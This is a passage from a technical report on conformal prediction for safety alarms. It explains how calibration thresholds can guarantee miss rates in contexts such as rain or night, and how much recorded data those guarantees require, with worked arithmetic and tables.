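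Errors in the label can matter a great deal for true rain. Suppose 10% of dangers happen in rain, and the sensor recognises 80% of those and never reports rain in dry weather (own arithmetic). The other 20% go to the dry threshold. They make up only 2.2% of the dangers labelled dry, so the alarm can miss every one and still keep its 5% miss rate for that label. The miss rate in true rain can then be as high as

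0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

If the sensor recognises 98% of rainy dangers, the limit is 6.9%. False reports of rain also loosen the guarantee, because they add easier cases to the rain group. If the sensor recognises 80% of rainy dangers, labelling 5% of dry dangers as rain raises the limit from 24% to 26%.

A more sensitive sensor setting misses less rain but raises more false alarms. If the label "possible rain" catches all rainy dangers but only a third of the dangers it covers are rainy, the miss rate in rain can reach 15%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles unobserved contexts more directly by giving each example a probability of belonging to a context, such as 70% for rain. The theory assumes that these probabilities are known exactly for every combination of situation and outcome. In practice, an engineer would have to estimate them from examples with recorded weather.

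### Choosing the contexts in advance

The proof assumes that the rule for assigning contexts is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues and Vovk both allow the rule to depend on the training set. An engineer can therefore define contexts as the conditions in which the model made large errors during training, but searching the calibration set for such conditions breaks the guarantee.

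An engineer might try five definitions of rain, based on signals such as the wipers, the rain sensor and the forecast, and keep the one with the lowest threshold because it causes the fewest false alarms. If each definition selected a different set of 19 dangers from the same distribution, the average miss rate would be 11% instead of 5% (own arithmetic). Real definitions overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but counting the examples in the chosen context would not reveal it.

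Setting aside part of the calibration set for the choice avoids the problem but uses up scarce examples. Zhou and Sesia instead make the choice on the full calibration set and correct for doing so. For each new case, their method adds the case to the calibration set with each possible outcome in turn. Each time, it leaves out one example after another, checks whether a prediction set calibrated on the rest would have missed it, and computes the miss rate in every group. If the worst group's miss rate is significantly above α, the method selects the attribute that defines that group, such as sex or age. The final prediction set combines the pooled set with the sets calibrated for the selected attribute. For a single score, this means using the larger of the pooled and context thresholds.

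The guarantee holds for the group defined by the selected attribute, even though the method uses the data to select it. Groups that the method doesn't select have no guarantee of their own. In a simulated diagnosis task, women were both rarer in the data and harder to diagnose. For two women shown as examples, the pooled sets missed the true diagnosis, and sets calibrated on every combination of race, sex and age were too large to be informative. Zhou and Sesia's method selected sex and gave smaller sets. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) also uses the data to determine which groups to protect.

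An engineer can take the larger of the two thresholds for contexts fixed in advance too. If rain is no harder than dry weather, the pooled threshold keeps a small, unrepresentative sample of rainy dangers from setting the alarm too low. If rain is harder, the pooled threshold is usually lower and changes nothing. But in easy contexts, the car loses the lower threshold that separate calibration would have allowed. With six rainy dangers, the rule doesn't help because the larger threshold is still infinite.

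## One threshold rule for many overlapping conditions

A drive through a city on a rainy night belongs to three contexts at once, so separate calibration gives the car three thresholds. Using the highest keeps the guarantee in all three contexts but makes the prediction sets larger than the target requires. For example, the night threshold is calibrated on all night drives, including rainy ones, so if the car uses a higher rain threshold on rainy nights, it covers more night drives than it needs to. An engineer can instead fit one formula that gives a threshold for every combination of conditions and meets the target in rain, at night and in cities without this excess.

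### Coverage as a family of weighted averages

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start by restating coverage as a weighted average. Choose a weight f(X) for each situation and require that

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α))] = 0,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the prediction set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. For a 5% miss rate, the bracket equals 0.05 for a covered outcome and −0.95 for a missed one, so it averages to zero when the sets cover 95% of outcomes.

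A weight of 1 everywhere gives marginal coverage, and a weight of 1 in rain and 0 elsewhere gives coverage in rain. No method can guarantee a zero for every f and still produce informative sets, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for weighted sums of d features that the engineer picks. Here the features could be a constant and indicators for rain, night and city, so d = 4.

The same family also covers changes in the mix of conditions. A weight of 2 in rain and 1 elsewhere describes a region where the ratio of rain to dry weather is twice as high. This weight is the sum of the constant 1 and the rain indicator, so the guarantee also holds in that region, as long as only the mix changes and outcomes in each situation stay as likely as before.

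### Fitting thresholds with the quantile loss

The formula for the threshold comes from quantile regression, which minimises the quantile loss. For a score S and a proposed threshold t, the loss is

- (1−α)(S − t) if S is at least t,
- α(t − S) if S is below t.

With a 20% miss rate, the penalty is 0.8 for every metre by which the threshold falls short of a score and 0.2 for every metre by which it exceeds one. Suppose that, in the earlier example with nine braking runs, seven scores are below the threshold and two are above. Raising the threshold slightly then adds 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 per metre to the total penalty and removes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the total falls. With eight scores below and one above, raising it adds 1.6 and removes 0.8, so the total rises. The minimum is therefore at the eighth smallest score, 2.1 metres, which is the threshold that the standard recipe gave (own arithmetic).

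For several conditions, the single number t becomes a formula:

t(x) = b₀ + b₁ × rain + b₂ × night + b₃ × city,

where each condition counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. If the fit gave b₀ = 1.2 metres, b₁ = 1.5, b₂ = 0.4 and b₃ = −0.3, the threshold would be 1.2 metres on a dry motorway by day and 2.8 metres in a city on a rainy night.

Raising b₁ raises the threshold on rainy drives only. This adds α to the loss for each rainy drive already covered and subtracts 1−α for each one missed. At the best value of b₁ the two effects balance, so α × covered = (1−α) × missed, and the missed drives make up a fraction α of all rainy drives. The same balance holds for night and city drives, even though many drives belong to more than one context. The balance is slightly inexact because a few scores lie exactly on the fitted threshold. Gibbs and colleagues credit this link between the loss and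 coverage to Jung, Noarov and colleagues, who used it in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2023).

### Including the new situation in the fit

The balance holds for the calibration examples because the formula was fitted to them. The formula tends to miss new drives more often because they were not part of the fit. Gibbs and colleagues correct for this by including the new drive in the fit, as full conformal prediction does.

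1. Take the new situation x and a candidate value S for its unknown score.
2. Add the pair (x, S) to the n calibration examples and fit the coefficients to all n + 1.
3. Keep S if it is no larger than the fitted threshold at x.
4. Find S*, the largest value that passes. The prediction set contains every outcome with a score of at most S*.

When S is the true score of the new drive, the fit treats all n + 1 examples alike. If they are independent draws from one distribution, the new drive is no more likely to be a miss than any other example with the same weight, so the balance applies to it too. If the only feature is a constant, the method reduces to the standard recipe.

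For every context G on the list, Gibbs and colleagues prove that

1−α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) given X ∈ G) ≤ 1−α + d/((n+1) × P(G)),

where d is the number of contexts. The lower bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, while the upper bound requires scores with a continuous distribution. The upper bound limits how much larger than necessary the sets can be. With ten contexts, 1,000 examples and rain in a tenth of them, it allows an excess of 10 percentage points, which is no limit at all for a 95% target (own arithmetic). With 10,000 examples it allows one point.

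S* depends on the situation only through its features, so with three yes/no conditions there are eight thresholds, and the engineer can compute them all in advance (own observation) instead of fitting a regression for each new situation, which may be too slow for a moving car. Ten conditions give up to 1,024 thresholds. Continuous features such as speed require a calculation for each new value, which Gibbs and colleagues speed up by updating an existing fit instead of starting again.

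A 2023 test of the method used records of violent crime in American communities, with the percentages of four racial groups as features. It had 650 calibration examples, a 90% coverage target and 200 random splits. The pooled threshold met the target overall, but not when the average was weighted toward communities with a larger share of a particular group. The fitted rule met the target under the weighting for each of the four groups.

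A second test used microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments. The source experiment of a new image was unknown, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate it and used the classifier's probabilities as features. Coverage was then close to the target in each experiment and each cell type, while a pooled threshold gave very uneven coverage. An engineer could treat uncertain weather labels similarly, but the formal guarantee would hold for averages weighted by the estimated probabilities, not for coverage in each true weather condition.

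### Exact coverage through a random draw

The upper bound allows some excess coverage because scores can lie exactly on the fitted threshold. Gibbs and colleagues remove this excess with a random draw, which gives exactly 1−α coverage in every listed context for any calibration set size.

The fit assigns each example a dual variable, η. It equals −α if the score lies below the threshold and 1−α if it lies above. If the score lies exactly on the threshold, η takes a value in between, and these values make the η's in every context sum to zero. To decide whether an outcome belongs in the set, the method draws U uniformly at random between −α and 1−α and keeps the outcome if its η is below U.

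The set therefore keeps an outcome with probability 1−α−η, which is 1 if the outcome's score is below the threshold, 0 if it is above, and between 0 and 1 if it is equal to the threshold. By exchangeability, η also averages to zero for a new drive within each context, so the set contains the true outcome with probability exactly 1−α in each context.

This exactness doesn't make the sets useful. To exclude an arbitrarily large score in rain, the method must give it a high η, which the η values of the other rainy examples must offset. Each of those can be no lower than −0.05, so six rainy dangers can offset only 0.30 of the 0.95 required. The alarm therefore still sounds in at least 65% of rainy situations, as it does under separate calibration with a random draw (own derivation).

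### What a small calibration set costs

Without the random draw, the method excludes a score only if its η reaches 0.95. Each rainy example can offset at most 0.05 of that, so at least 19 are needed. Fitting one formula for all conditions therefore leaves the minimum of 1/α − 1 examples per context unchanged (own derivation).

The formula does help with combinations, because it adds the effects of rain and night. Nineteen dangers on rainy days, 19 on dry nights and one on a dry day are enough for a finite threshold on rainy nights, even if the log contains no rainy nights (own derivation). But the guarantee then covers rain as a whole and night as a whole, not their combination. An engineer who wants a guarantee for rainy nights can add an indicator for them, but then needs 19 examples from rainy nights.

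Adding features makes prediction sets larger even when each context has enough examples. Once the number of independent features reaches n + 1, the formula can fit every score exactly, including any candidate for the new one, so the prediction set contains everything. The sets start growing well before that point. Gibbs and colleagues simulated features unrelated to the outcome and found that the intervals became longer as they added more. A list of contexts should therefore leave out conditions that don't need a coverage guarantee.

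For richer families of weights, such as one weight centred on each possible situation, the researchers add a penalty that keeps the threshold from varying too sharply. Coverage can then miss its target, but the fit provides an estimate of the size of the miss. In the crime data, the estimates indicated too little coverage for communities with older populations and too much for those with high incomes. The researchers checked two such weightings against test data, and the estimates were accurate.

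The exact guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses too many dangers in rain. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, object that such an average does not rule out a method that ignores the data and randomly returns everything or nothing. They therefore measure the coverage error of the specific rule that a given calibration set produces.

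### A rule fitted once

Jung and colleagues' method fits the formula to the calibration set alone and then leaves it fixed, so the car only evaluates a short sum for each new situation. The engineer can also ask how well that formula covers each context. In Duchi's experiments, applying a fitted formula was 2,000 to 4,000 times as fast as computing a prediction set with Gibbs and colleagues' method.

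The drawback is that coverage tends to fall short when the formula has many coefficients. Duchi cites a result by Bai and colleagues for Gaussian inputs, by which average coverage falls below its target by about

(d/n) × (1/2 − α).

With ten examples per coefficient and a 5% target miss rate, coverage falls 4.5 points short, so the miss rate nearly doubles to 9.5%. With 100 examples per coefficient, the shortfall is less than half a point (own arithmetic). Simulations show a similar pattern. Gibbs and colleagues saw notable undercoverage at 10 and 20 examples per coefficient, and Duchi saw it mainly below about 10.

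Duchi tried two corrections, both of which fit the formula at a stricter miss rate than the engineer wants. The simpler one sets that rate to α − (1−α) × d/n and was somewhat too cautious in a simulation with a 90% coverage target. The other inverts the formula of Bai and colleagues and came closer to the target. Duchi has no proof for either. For a target miss rate of 5%, the stricter rate reaches zero at 19 examples per coefficient with the simpler correction and at 10 with the other, so neither can help below its own limit (own arithmetic).

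The two approaches perform alike with enough data. In a simulation with five separate contexts, Duchi found similar coverage for both with 800 calibration examples, but with fewer examples the fixed formula undercovered slightly within contexts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, he used 10,000 calibration images and ten random combinations of image features. Across slices that each held a fifth of the test images, coverage varied far more with a single threshold than with either fitted rule, and both fitted rules stayed near the 90% target.

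*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* extends the fixed formula to contexts that depend on the outcome as well as the situation. One list can then include overlapping contexts such as "dangerous and raining" and "dangerous at night". The threshold also depends on the candidate outcome, so a monitor uses different thresholds for "dangerous" and "safe".

Its experiments used large calibration sets. In one, a model predicted personal income in up to 31 American states from inputs that contained no information about the state, with 4,000 calibration examples per state. The method had the smallest average coverage error of the methods compared, although the gap between the best- and worst-covered states widened for every method as the number of states grew. In another experiment, on detecting toxic online comments in 16 overlapping groups, the method had the smallest average error when the groups averaged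 more than 500 calibration examples. When they averaged 250, using a separate threshold for each outcome label gave a smaller average error.

### Eighteen points at a thousand examples

Because the formula is fixed, researchers can bound its error in each context with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration set. All three bounds assume independent examples. Jung and colleagues also assume conditions on the distribution of the scores. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* requires scores without ties, which adding a little random noise to the scores ensures. Duchi's limit on the miss rate requires neither of these extra conditions.

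The table applies the bounds to ten contexts, a 5% miss rate and a context that makes up 10% of cases, such as rain. The figures were calculated for this report using natural logarithms, with the unspecified constants set to 1 and the confidence-level terms left out, so they show orders of magnitude, not guarantees.

| Bound | Size of the error term | Points at n = 1,000 | Points at n = 100,000 |
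|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | (d × log n / (p² × n))^(1/4) | 162 | 58 |
| *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* | (√(d/n) + d/n) / p | 110 | 10 |
| Duchi, leading term | √(α(1−α) × d × log n / (p × n)) | 18 | 2.3 |
| Duchi, second term | d × log n / (p × n) | 69 | 1.2 |

Duchi's bound is the best here because it accounts for misses being rare and divides by the square root of p in its leading term. But that term alone adds 18 points, which is too loose to be useful to an engineer who wants a 5% miss rate, since it allows 23% in rain. The second term is larger at this sample size and raises the limit to 92%, while a plain marginal guarantee already keeps the miss rate in rain at or below 50%.

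At 100,000 examples, the two terms together allow a miss rate of 8.5%. Reducing the leading term to one percentage point would take about 630,000 examples (our calculation). For a warning system calibrated on dangerous situations, each example would have to be a recorded dangerous situation.

### How much better a rule can do than its bound

Such a bound has to hold for every distribution and any pattern of overlap, so actual errors may be much smaller. We can calculate the difference in the simplest case, where the ten contexts don't overlap and each has 100 of the 1,000 examples. Fitting the formula then means taking a quantile in each context separately, say the 95th smallest of its 100 scores, and the Beta law gives the exact distribution of coverage (own arithmetic).

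The miss rate in each context then averages 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 95% confidence, it is at most 13.5% in all ten contexts at once. This bound is still well above 5%, but far below the 23% from Duchi's leading term alone. Much of the difference comes from the factor d, which allows for a rain threshold that depends on all ten coefficients, even though the threshold depends on only one when contexts don't overlap.

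Better proofs could therefore tighten the bounds, but only up to a point. Areces and colleagues prove that for a family of contexts with VC dimension d, no way of setting thresholds from n examples can guarantee an expected coverage error below

c × √(d × α(1−α)/n),

where c is a fixed constant and n is at least some multiple of d/(α(1−α)). The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. The error here is a weighted average over situations, where each weight is +1 or −1 and the choice of signs makes the average as large as possible.

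The proof places all situations at d points, chosen so that the family can assign + or − to each point independently. Choosing the signs to match the errors prevents overcoverage at one point from cancelling undercoverage at another. Keeping the error small then requires estimating d separate quantiles, each from only about n/d examples. The result holds even when the score density stays between 1/2 and 3/2 on [0, 1], so assuming a smooth score distribution would not avoid it.

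With ten contexts, a 5% miss rate and 1,000 examples, the expression without its constant is 2.2 points, close to the 2.3 points from the Beta law. With 100,000 examples it is 0.2 points. Reaching one point takes 4,750 examples, or 475 per context, compared with the 630,000 that Duchi's leading term requires (own arithmetic). Halving the error takes four times as many examples, and doubling the number of contexts doubles the number needed for the same error.

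This limit is consistent with the exact coverage that Gibbs and colleagues prove, because their guarantee averages over calibration sets. Sets that give too much coverage in rain offset sets that give too little, whereas Areces and colleagues count both as errors. They also show that the fixed formula achieves the best possible dependence on d and n, apart from terms that vanish faster as n grows. For a fixed miss rate and a large sample, no method can therefore improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

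Separate thresholds for each context are better for an engineer who needs a statement about one installed alarm and has data on about a thousand dangers. They require 104 dangers in each of ten contexts to give 95% confidence in all ten at once. If the contexts overlap, one danger can count toward several of them. These cautious thresholds cause more false alarms than a fitted formula would.

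## Thresholds that adapt to similar situations

A log may record rain as yes or no, although drizzle and a cloudburst affect braking differently, and it may not record glare at all. An engineer can handle such unlabeled contexts by using a better nonconformity score, computing the threshold mainly from similar calibration examples, or letting a model learn which features matter. No method can guarantee coverage in every exact situation, so these methods offer weaker finite-sample guarantees, and much of the support for them comes from large-sample theory and test results.

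### Scores that account for difficulty

Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), starts from a model that predicts a range. For a 5% miss rate, the model estimates the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the outcome in situation x, written l(x) and u(x). The score is

s(x, y) = max( l(x) − y, y − u(x) ).

An outcome outside the range gets a positive score equal to its distance from the range, and an outcome inside gets a negative score. The threshold q comes from the usual rank formula, and the prediction set runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q.

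Suppose the model predicts a stopping distance of 14 to 22 metres in heavy rain. A measured distance of 23.5 metres scores 1.5, and one of 16 metres scores −2. If the threshold is 0.7 metres, the interval is 13.3 to 22.7 metres. On a dry road, where the model predicts 15 to 17 metres, the same threshold gives a narrower interval of 14.3 to 17.7 metres.

With a finite calibration set, the rank argument guarantees only marginal coverage for this method. Coverage would be correct in every situation if the two quantile estimates were exact. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) prove that the method is efficient in large samples under additional assumptions and find that it typically gives narrower intervals than a rival method, but neither result bounds the error of a particular trained model in a situation such as heavy rain.

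A simulation in Lee and Ren (2025), *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, shows how much the choice of score can matter. The outcome was five times as noisy in one fifth of situations as in the rest, and the target miss rate was 20%. When the score was the absolute error, a single threshold set with 2,000 calibration examples covered too few outcomes in some situations, probably those in the noisy fifth. If the model predicted the average outcome perfectly, the miss rate would be about 72% there and 7% elsewhere (own calculation). When the score was based on estimated quantiles, the standard recipe gave low miss rates in all situations.

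Learning a score takes data too. In an inventory-planning study, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) found that dividing errors by a learned estimate of their size can backfire when the model producing that estimate adds noise. An engineer who trains an alarm's score on recorded dangers can't reuse them for split calibration. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 calibration dangers for a finite threshold, so with 60 recorded dangers, at most 41 can go to training.

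### Weighting calibration runs by similarity

Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, keeps the score and changes the threshold instead. Each calibration example gets a weight that falls with its distance from the new situation, for example

weight = exp( −distance² / (2h²) ),

where the bandwidth h determines how quickly similarity fades. The new situation has distance zero from itself and therefore weight 1, which the method assigns to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches a fraction 1−α of the total. With equal weights, this is the standard recipe.

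We can extend the example of the nine braking runs by assuming that runs 2, 4, 6 and 8 took place in rain of 1, 4, 2 and 6 millimetres per hour, respectively, and the others in dry weather. A bandwidth of 2 millimetres per hour and a 20% miss rate then give the following thresholds, calculated for this report.

| Rain during the new drive | Sum of the nine weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 1.3 m |
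| 3 mm per hour | 4.3 | 3.2 m |
| 6 mm per hour | 1.8 | infinite |
| Any (standard recipe) | 9 | 2.1 m |

A run with weight 0.5 counts as half an example, so the sum of the weights is an effective sample size. The threshold is finite only if this sum is at least 1/α − 1, the same minimum as for unweighted examples (own derivation). For a 20% miss rate (α = 0.2) the minimum is 4, and the weights of the runs in the table sum to less than that for heavy rain.

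Defining similarity by more variables quickly shrinks the effective sample size. Suppose 1,000 examples are spread evenly over the range of each variable, and the bandwidth is a twentieth of that range. Away from the edges, the weights sum to about 125 for one variable, 16 for two and 2 for three (own arithmetic). A 5% miss rate requires an effective sample size of 19, so even two variables are usually too many at this bandwidth. A wider bandwidth increases the effective sample size but treats less similar situations as alike.

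Guan proves that simple weighting can also lose the marginal guarantee, with overall coverage that is arbitrarily high or low. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, explain that weights centred on the new situation give a threshold for a random situation near it, which may not suit the new one. For example, heavy rain is rarer than moderate rain, so most neighbours of a drive in heavy rain come from easier conditions.

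Guan's remedy adjusts the level of the weighted quantile until the same rule, applied to each of the n + 1 examples in turn, covers at least a fraction 1−α of them. This restores marginal coverage for any distribution. Coverage near a particular x still depends on smoothness assumptions, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call the conditions needed for such results strong.

### Coverage near a randomly chosen point

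Hore and Barber get a local guarantee without smoothness assumptions by moving the centre of the weights at random.

1. Observe the new situation x.
2. Draw a random point x̃ near it, using the similarity function as a probability density.
3. Weight the calibration examples, and the new situation, by their closeness to x̃.
4. Compute the weighted threshold, with the new situation's weight on an infinite score.

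The draw depends only on the new situation, so the calibration examples keep their original distribution once x̃ is known. The new situation follows that distribution reweighted towards x̃. Since the engineer chose the similarity function, this reweighting is known, and an existing method for known changes in the mix of situations corrects for it. Therefore

P(miss given x̃) ≤ α for almost every x̃,

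and averaging over x̃ gives marginal coverage.

Suppose the car measures 3.0 millimetres of rain per hour and randomly draws the value 3.4. The guarantee then applies on average to all drives on which the car might have drawn 3.4, most of them in similar rain, but not to drives at exactly 3.0 alone. The threshold is also random, so two cars with identical sensor readings and calibration data may respond differently.

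Hore and Barber convert this into a bound for any region of situations. For a ball of radius r, with equal weights within distance h of x̃, the miss rate is at most α plus the fraction of the ball's situations that lie within 2h of its edge. If situations are spread evenly over the ball, the extra term is

1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d,

where d is the number of variables. The next table shows what it takes to keep this term at 5 percentage points, so that the miss rate in the ball is at most 10% for α = 5%, while a neighbourhood inside the ball contains 19 examples on average (own arithmetic).

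| Variables | Neighbourhood radius | Examples needed inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r/40 | 760 |
| 2 | r/79 | about 119,000 |
| 3 | r/118 | about 31 million |

The bound may be pessimistic, but it is all an engineer can cite about the method's performance in the ball without further assumptions. If rain intensity is the only variable, collecting 760 examples in the relevant range may be feasible for ordinary driving data, but it is not feasible for recorded dangerous events.

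### What smoothness buys

Smoothness assumptions justify learning from examples collected under similar conditions. If the distribution of stopping distances changes gradually with rain intensity, a window of width h introduces a bias of order h^s, where a larger s means smoother change. The window contains about n × h^d examples, so random error is of order 1/√(n × h^d). The two errors balance when h is of order n^(−1/(2s+d)), and both are then of order n^(−s/(2s+d)).

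Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, proves a precise version of this. The largest error in conditional coverage over all situations has order

(log n / n)^(s/(2s+d)),

and no method can improve on this order unless its sets are much larger than necessary. The theorem requires s to be at least 1, along with conditions on how the outcome density behaves near the edge of the ideal set. Ignoring the logarithm, the growth in data is as follows (own arithmetic).

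| Smoothness s | Context variables d | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 times as much | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 5 | 128 times | 10 million times |
| 2 | 5 | 23 times | about 32,000 times |

With density-based scores, Ohn finds that the coverage error of a single threshold can shrink at a slower rate, which also depends on the dimension of the outcome. At that rate, for a one-dimensional outcome and s = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with one context variable and 256 times as much with five. Ohn's alternative first fits a rough model of the outcome's distribution, which gives a nested family of candidate sets for each situation. It then uses fresh data from nearby situations to estimate how often each candidate contains the outcome. Its coverage error shrinks at the faster rate even if the rough model is wrong, though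 the sets may then have a poor shape.

These rates describe how error falls as data accumulate, but an engineer can't use them to calculate the error at n = 1,000 because the constants depend on unknown properties of the distribution. The rates also depend on a smoothness assumption that no finite sample can confirm.

### Learned features

A camera image has too many dimensions for distances between raw pixels to be useful, so several methods first reduce it to a few learned features. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, reduce each image to two numbers, the classifier's confidence and a trust score. The trust score compares the image's distance to training images of the predicted class with its distance to training images of other classes. High confidence with a low trust score suggests an overconfident mistake.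 They then fit the threshold as a polynomial in the two numbers, using the method that Gibbs and colleagues developed for named groups.

They tested this with a 90% coverage target on ImageNet, the scene dataset Places365, and "long-tailed" versions in which some classes are rare. They sorted the test images into bins by confidence and trust. In the table, the gap is the average distance between a bin's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. The size is the average number of labels in a set.

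| Dataset | Single threshold: gap, size | Fitted formula: gap, size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.35, 4.3 | 4.37, 22.4 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 4.47, 50.4 | 2.21, 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.78, 14.2 | 4.38, 16.0 |
| Places365, long-tailed | 5.55, 43.5 | 1.72, 37.1 |

Coverage became more even on all four datasets, but on ImageNet the prediction sets became five times as large. Kaur and colleagues describe the increase in size as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. When measured across image classes, evenness improved on both versions of ImageNet, hardly changed on Places365 and became slightly worse on the long-tailed version of Places365. On photographs of skin conditions, coverage for the worst-covered skin type rose from 86% to 87%, although the method didn't use skin type. The average coverage gap across skin types fell from 1.88 to 1.73 points, a difference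 about as large as the standard errors.

Kaur and colleagues state a guarantee for every combination of a confidence band and a trust band, but they base it on a formula with one term per confidence band and one per trust band. As in the rain and night example, such a formula guarantees coverage in each band but not in each combination (own observation). The polynomials in their experiments guarantee certain weighted averages instead of coverage in any band.

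In *SpeedCP*, Liu, Jung and colleagues measure similarity in the internal features of a neural network and fit the threshold with a faster algorithm. They tested it on molecules, with 500 calibration examples in one dataset, and report stable coverage across regions of the feature space. They state that the guarantee is local in the learned features and does not extend to every raw input. If a network represents glare and bright sunshine in the same way, a threshold based on its features will be the same for both.

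An engineer can also use learned features to divide situations into groups. If the division comes from separate data, the guarantee and the minimum sample size are the same as for named weather conditions. But the groups may not correspond to anything a safety engineer would recognise.

### Penalising uneven coverage

Lee and Ren propose a weaker target that a method can guarantee with a finite sample and no smoothness assumptions. Let R be the miss rate in a randomly chosen neighbourhood of situations, for a given calibration set. L^k coverage requires

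(E[R^k])^(1/k) ≤ α,

where the average runs over neighbourhoods and calibration sets. For k = 1 this is an ordinary average, much like marginal coverage. For k = 2 it is equivalent to

(average of R)² + variance of R ≤ α²,

so any unevenness has to be offset by a lower average miss rate. The car that misses 1.1% of outcomes in dry weather and 40% in rain has an average miss rate of 5%, but its L² value is 12.7% if each neighbourhood lies entirely in one kind of weather (own arithmetic).

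The definition also implies that a group making up a share p of all neighbourhoods has an average miss rate of at most α/p^(1/k) (own derivation). With α = 5% and p = 10%, this limit is 50% for k = 1, 16% for k = 2 and 8% for k = 5. Under a similar bound from Lee and Ren, R is at least twice the target in at most a quarter of cases when k = 2.

The method works because two independent drives from the same neighbourhood are both misses with probability R². It divides the calibration set into pairs and draws a random neighbourhood for each pair. It then raises a common threshold until double misses make up at most a fraction α² of the pairs. This fraction weights each pair by how well it fits its neighbourhood and includes a small correction for the finite sample. The exact guarantee uses an estimate of each neighbourhood's size from the training data.

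A finite threshold at α = 5% requires about 1/α² = 400 pairs that fall inside their own neighbourhoods. If a neighbourhood contains 10% of situations, only 1% of pairs fall inside, so the method needs about 40,000 pairs, or 80,000 examples (own derivation). Lee and Ren acknowledge that small neighbourhoods can leave the sets uninformative. They recommend smooth weights, and k = 2 because larger k needs far more data.

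Using a stricter threshold everywhere is cruder but needs much less data. A threshold at the largest of 282 scores gives the same L² guarantee for neighbourhoods with a 10% share (own derivation). Its average miss rate is only 0.35%, so its sets are wide. Lee and Ren's method becomes attractive with abundant data because it can detect when coverage is already even and leave the threshold close to the ordinary one.

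In their simulation with noisy and quiet situations, the method widened the sets and reduced miss rates in most situations when the score was poor. When the score was good, its sets were almost the same as the standard ones. In a second simulation with ten variables, it met its target at every level from 5% to 30%, but some of the neighbourhoods were very broad. At the largest bandwidth, even the two most distant situations possible had a similarity weight of 0.57 (own arithmetic). The researchers also predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, using 2,000 calibration examples. The method's estimated local miss rates stayed below the target in almost all cases, while those of the standard method often did not.

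The method still uses one threshold for all situations. It makes the whole system more cautious when coverage is uneven, so the difficulty of predicting in rain leaves drivers in dry weather with a system that is more cautious than they need.

### Changing the shape of the set

A threshold can enlarge or shrink a prediction set but can't change its proportions. If the outcome is the position of another car, rain may increase errors along the lane far more than errors across it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, therefore choose the shape during calibration as well. Their algorithm alternates between finding weights that expose the worst coverage errors and adjusting the sets to reduce them. With a rich enough family of weights, this minimises the mean squared coverage error,

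E[ (P(miss given Z) − α)² ],

where Z is any context of interest. Z may be available only during calibration, such as a label for glare that an annotator added by hand.

Bao and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds on how far this error exceeds the smallest error possible within the chosen family of sets. For named groups, the error falls at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. But if no set in the family fits well in heavy rain, coverage there can still be poor under this bound. Unlike L² coverage, this measure also penalises excess coverage, so a rule can have a nonzero error without missing too often anywhere.

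Average set size is a poor criterion for choosing between such methods. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) shows that the shortest sets with correct marginal coverage can differ from those with correct coverage in every situation. Suppose errors are normally distributed and twice as large in half of all situations. The shortest intervals with 90% coverage overall miss about 14% of outcomes in the difficult half and 6% in the easy half (own calculation). They are only 2% shorter on average than intervals that miss 10% in each half, so even a slight preference for shorter sets can shift misses to difficult situations.

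### Use in a safety argument

Among adaptive methods, changing the score has the strongest case. An engineer with a fixed calibration set can replace the absolute error with a quantile-based score and keep the full marginal guarantee, provided the training data are separate. This requires no weather labels or additional calibration examples, and a good score also makes coverage more even across situations. Local weights can improve on this when there are many examples and only one or two variables matter.

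A safety argument, however, usually needs a claim such as "the alarm misses at most 5% of dangers in heavy rain". None of these methods can prove that from a few dozen dangers. The engineer would also have to assume that the score is accurate in heavy rain, that outcomes change smoothly with rain intensity, or that the learned features distinguish heavy rain from other conditions. Testing the claim directly requires recorded dangers in heavy rain, and an engineer who has enough of them can use them to calibrate a separate threshold.

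An engineer can also combine the two approaches by training an adaptive score and then calibrating it separately for each named condition. The guarantee in rain then holds even if the score is poor, and a good score is likely to improve coverage across different intensities of rain.

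## Why robots run short of calibration data

A rain threshold with a 5% miss rate needs at least 19 calibration examples from rain, and a camera that takes 20 frames a second records that many frames in less than a second. But all 19 show the same road, the same traffic and the same shower, so they amount to little more than one example. A robot's log therefore contains far fewer examples than frames. The robot also needs more examples when it plans many steps ahead, changes its own behaviour or moves to a place with different weather.

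### Counting drives instead of frames

The rank argument requires exchangeable examples. Frames from several drives are not exchangeable, because scores within one drive are more alike than scores from different drives, and shuffling frames across drives would destroy that pattern.

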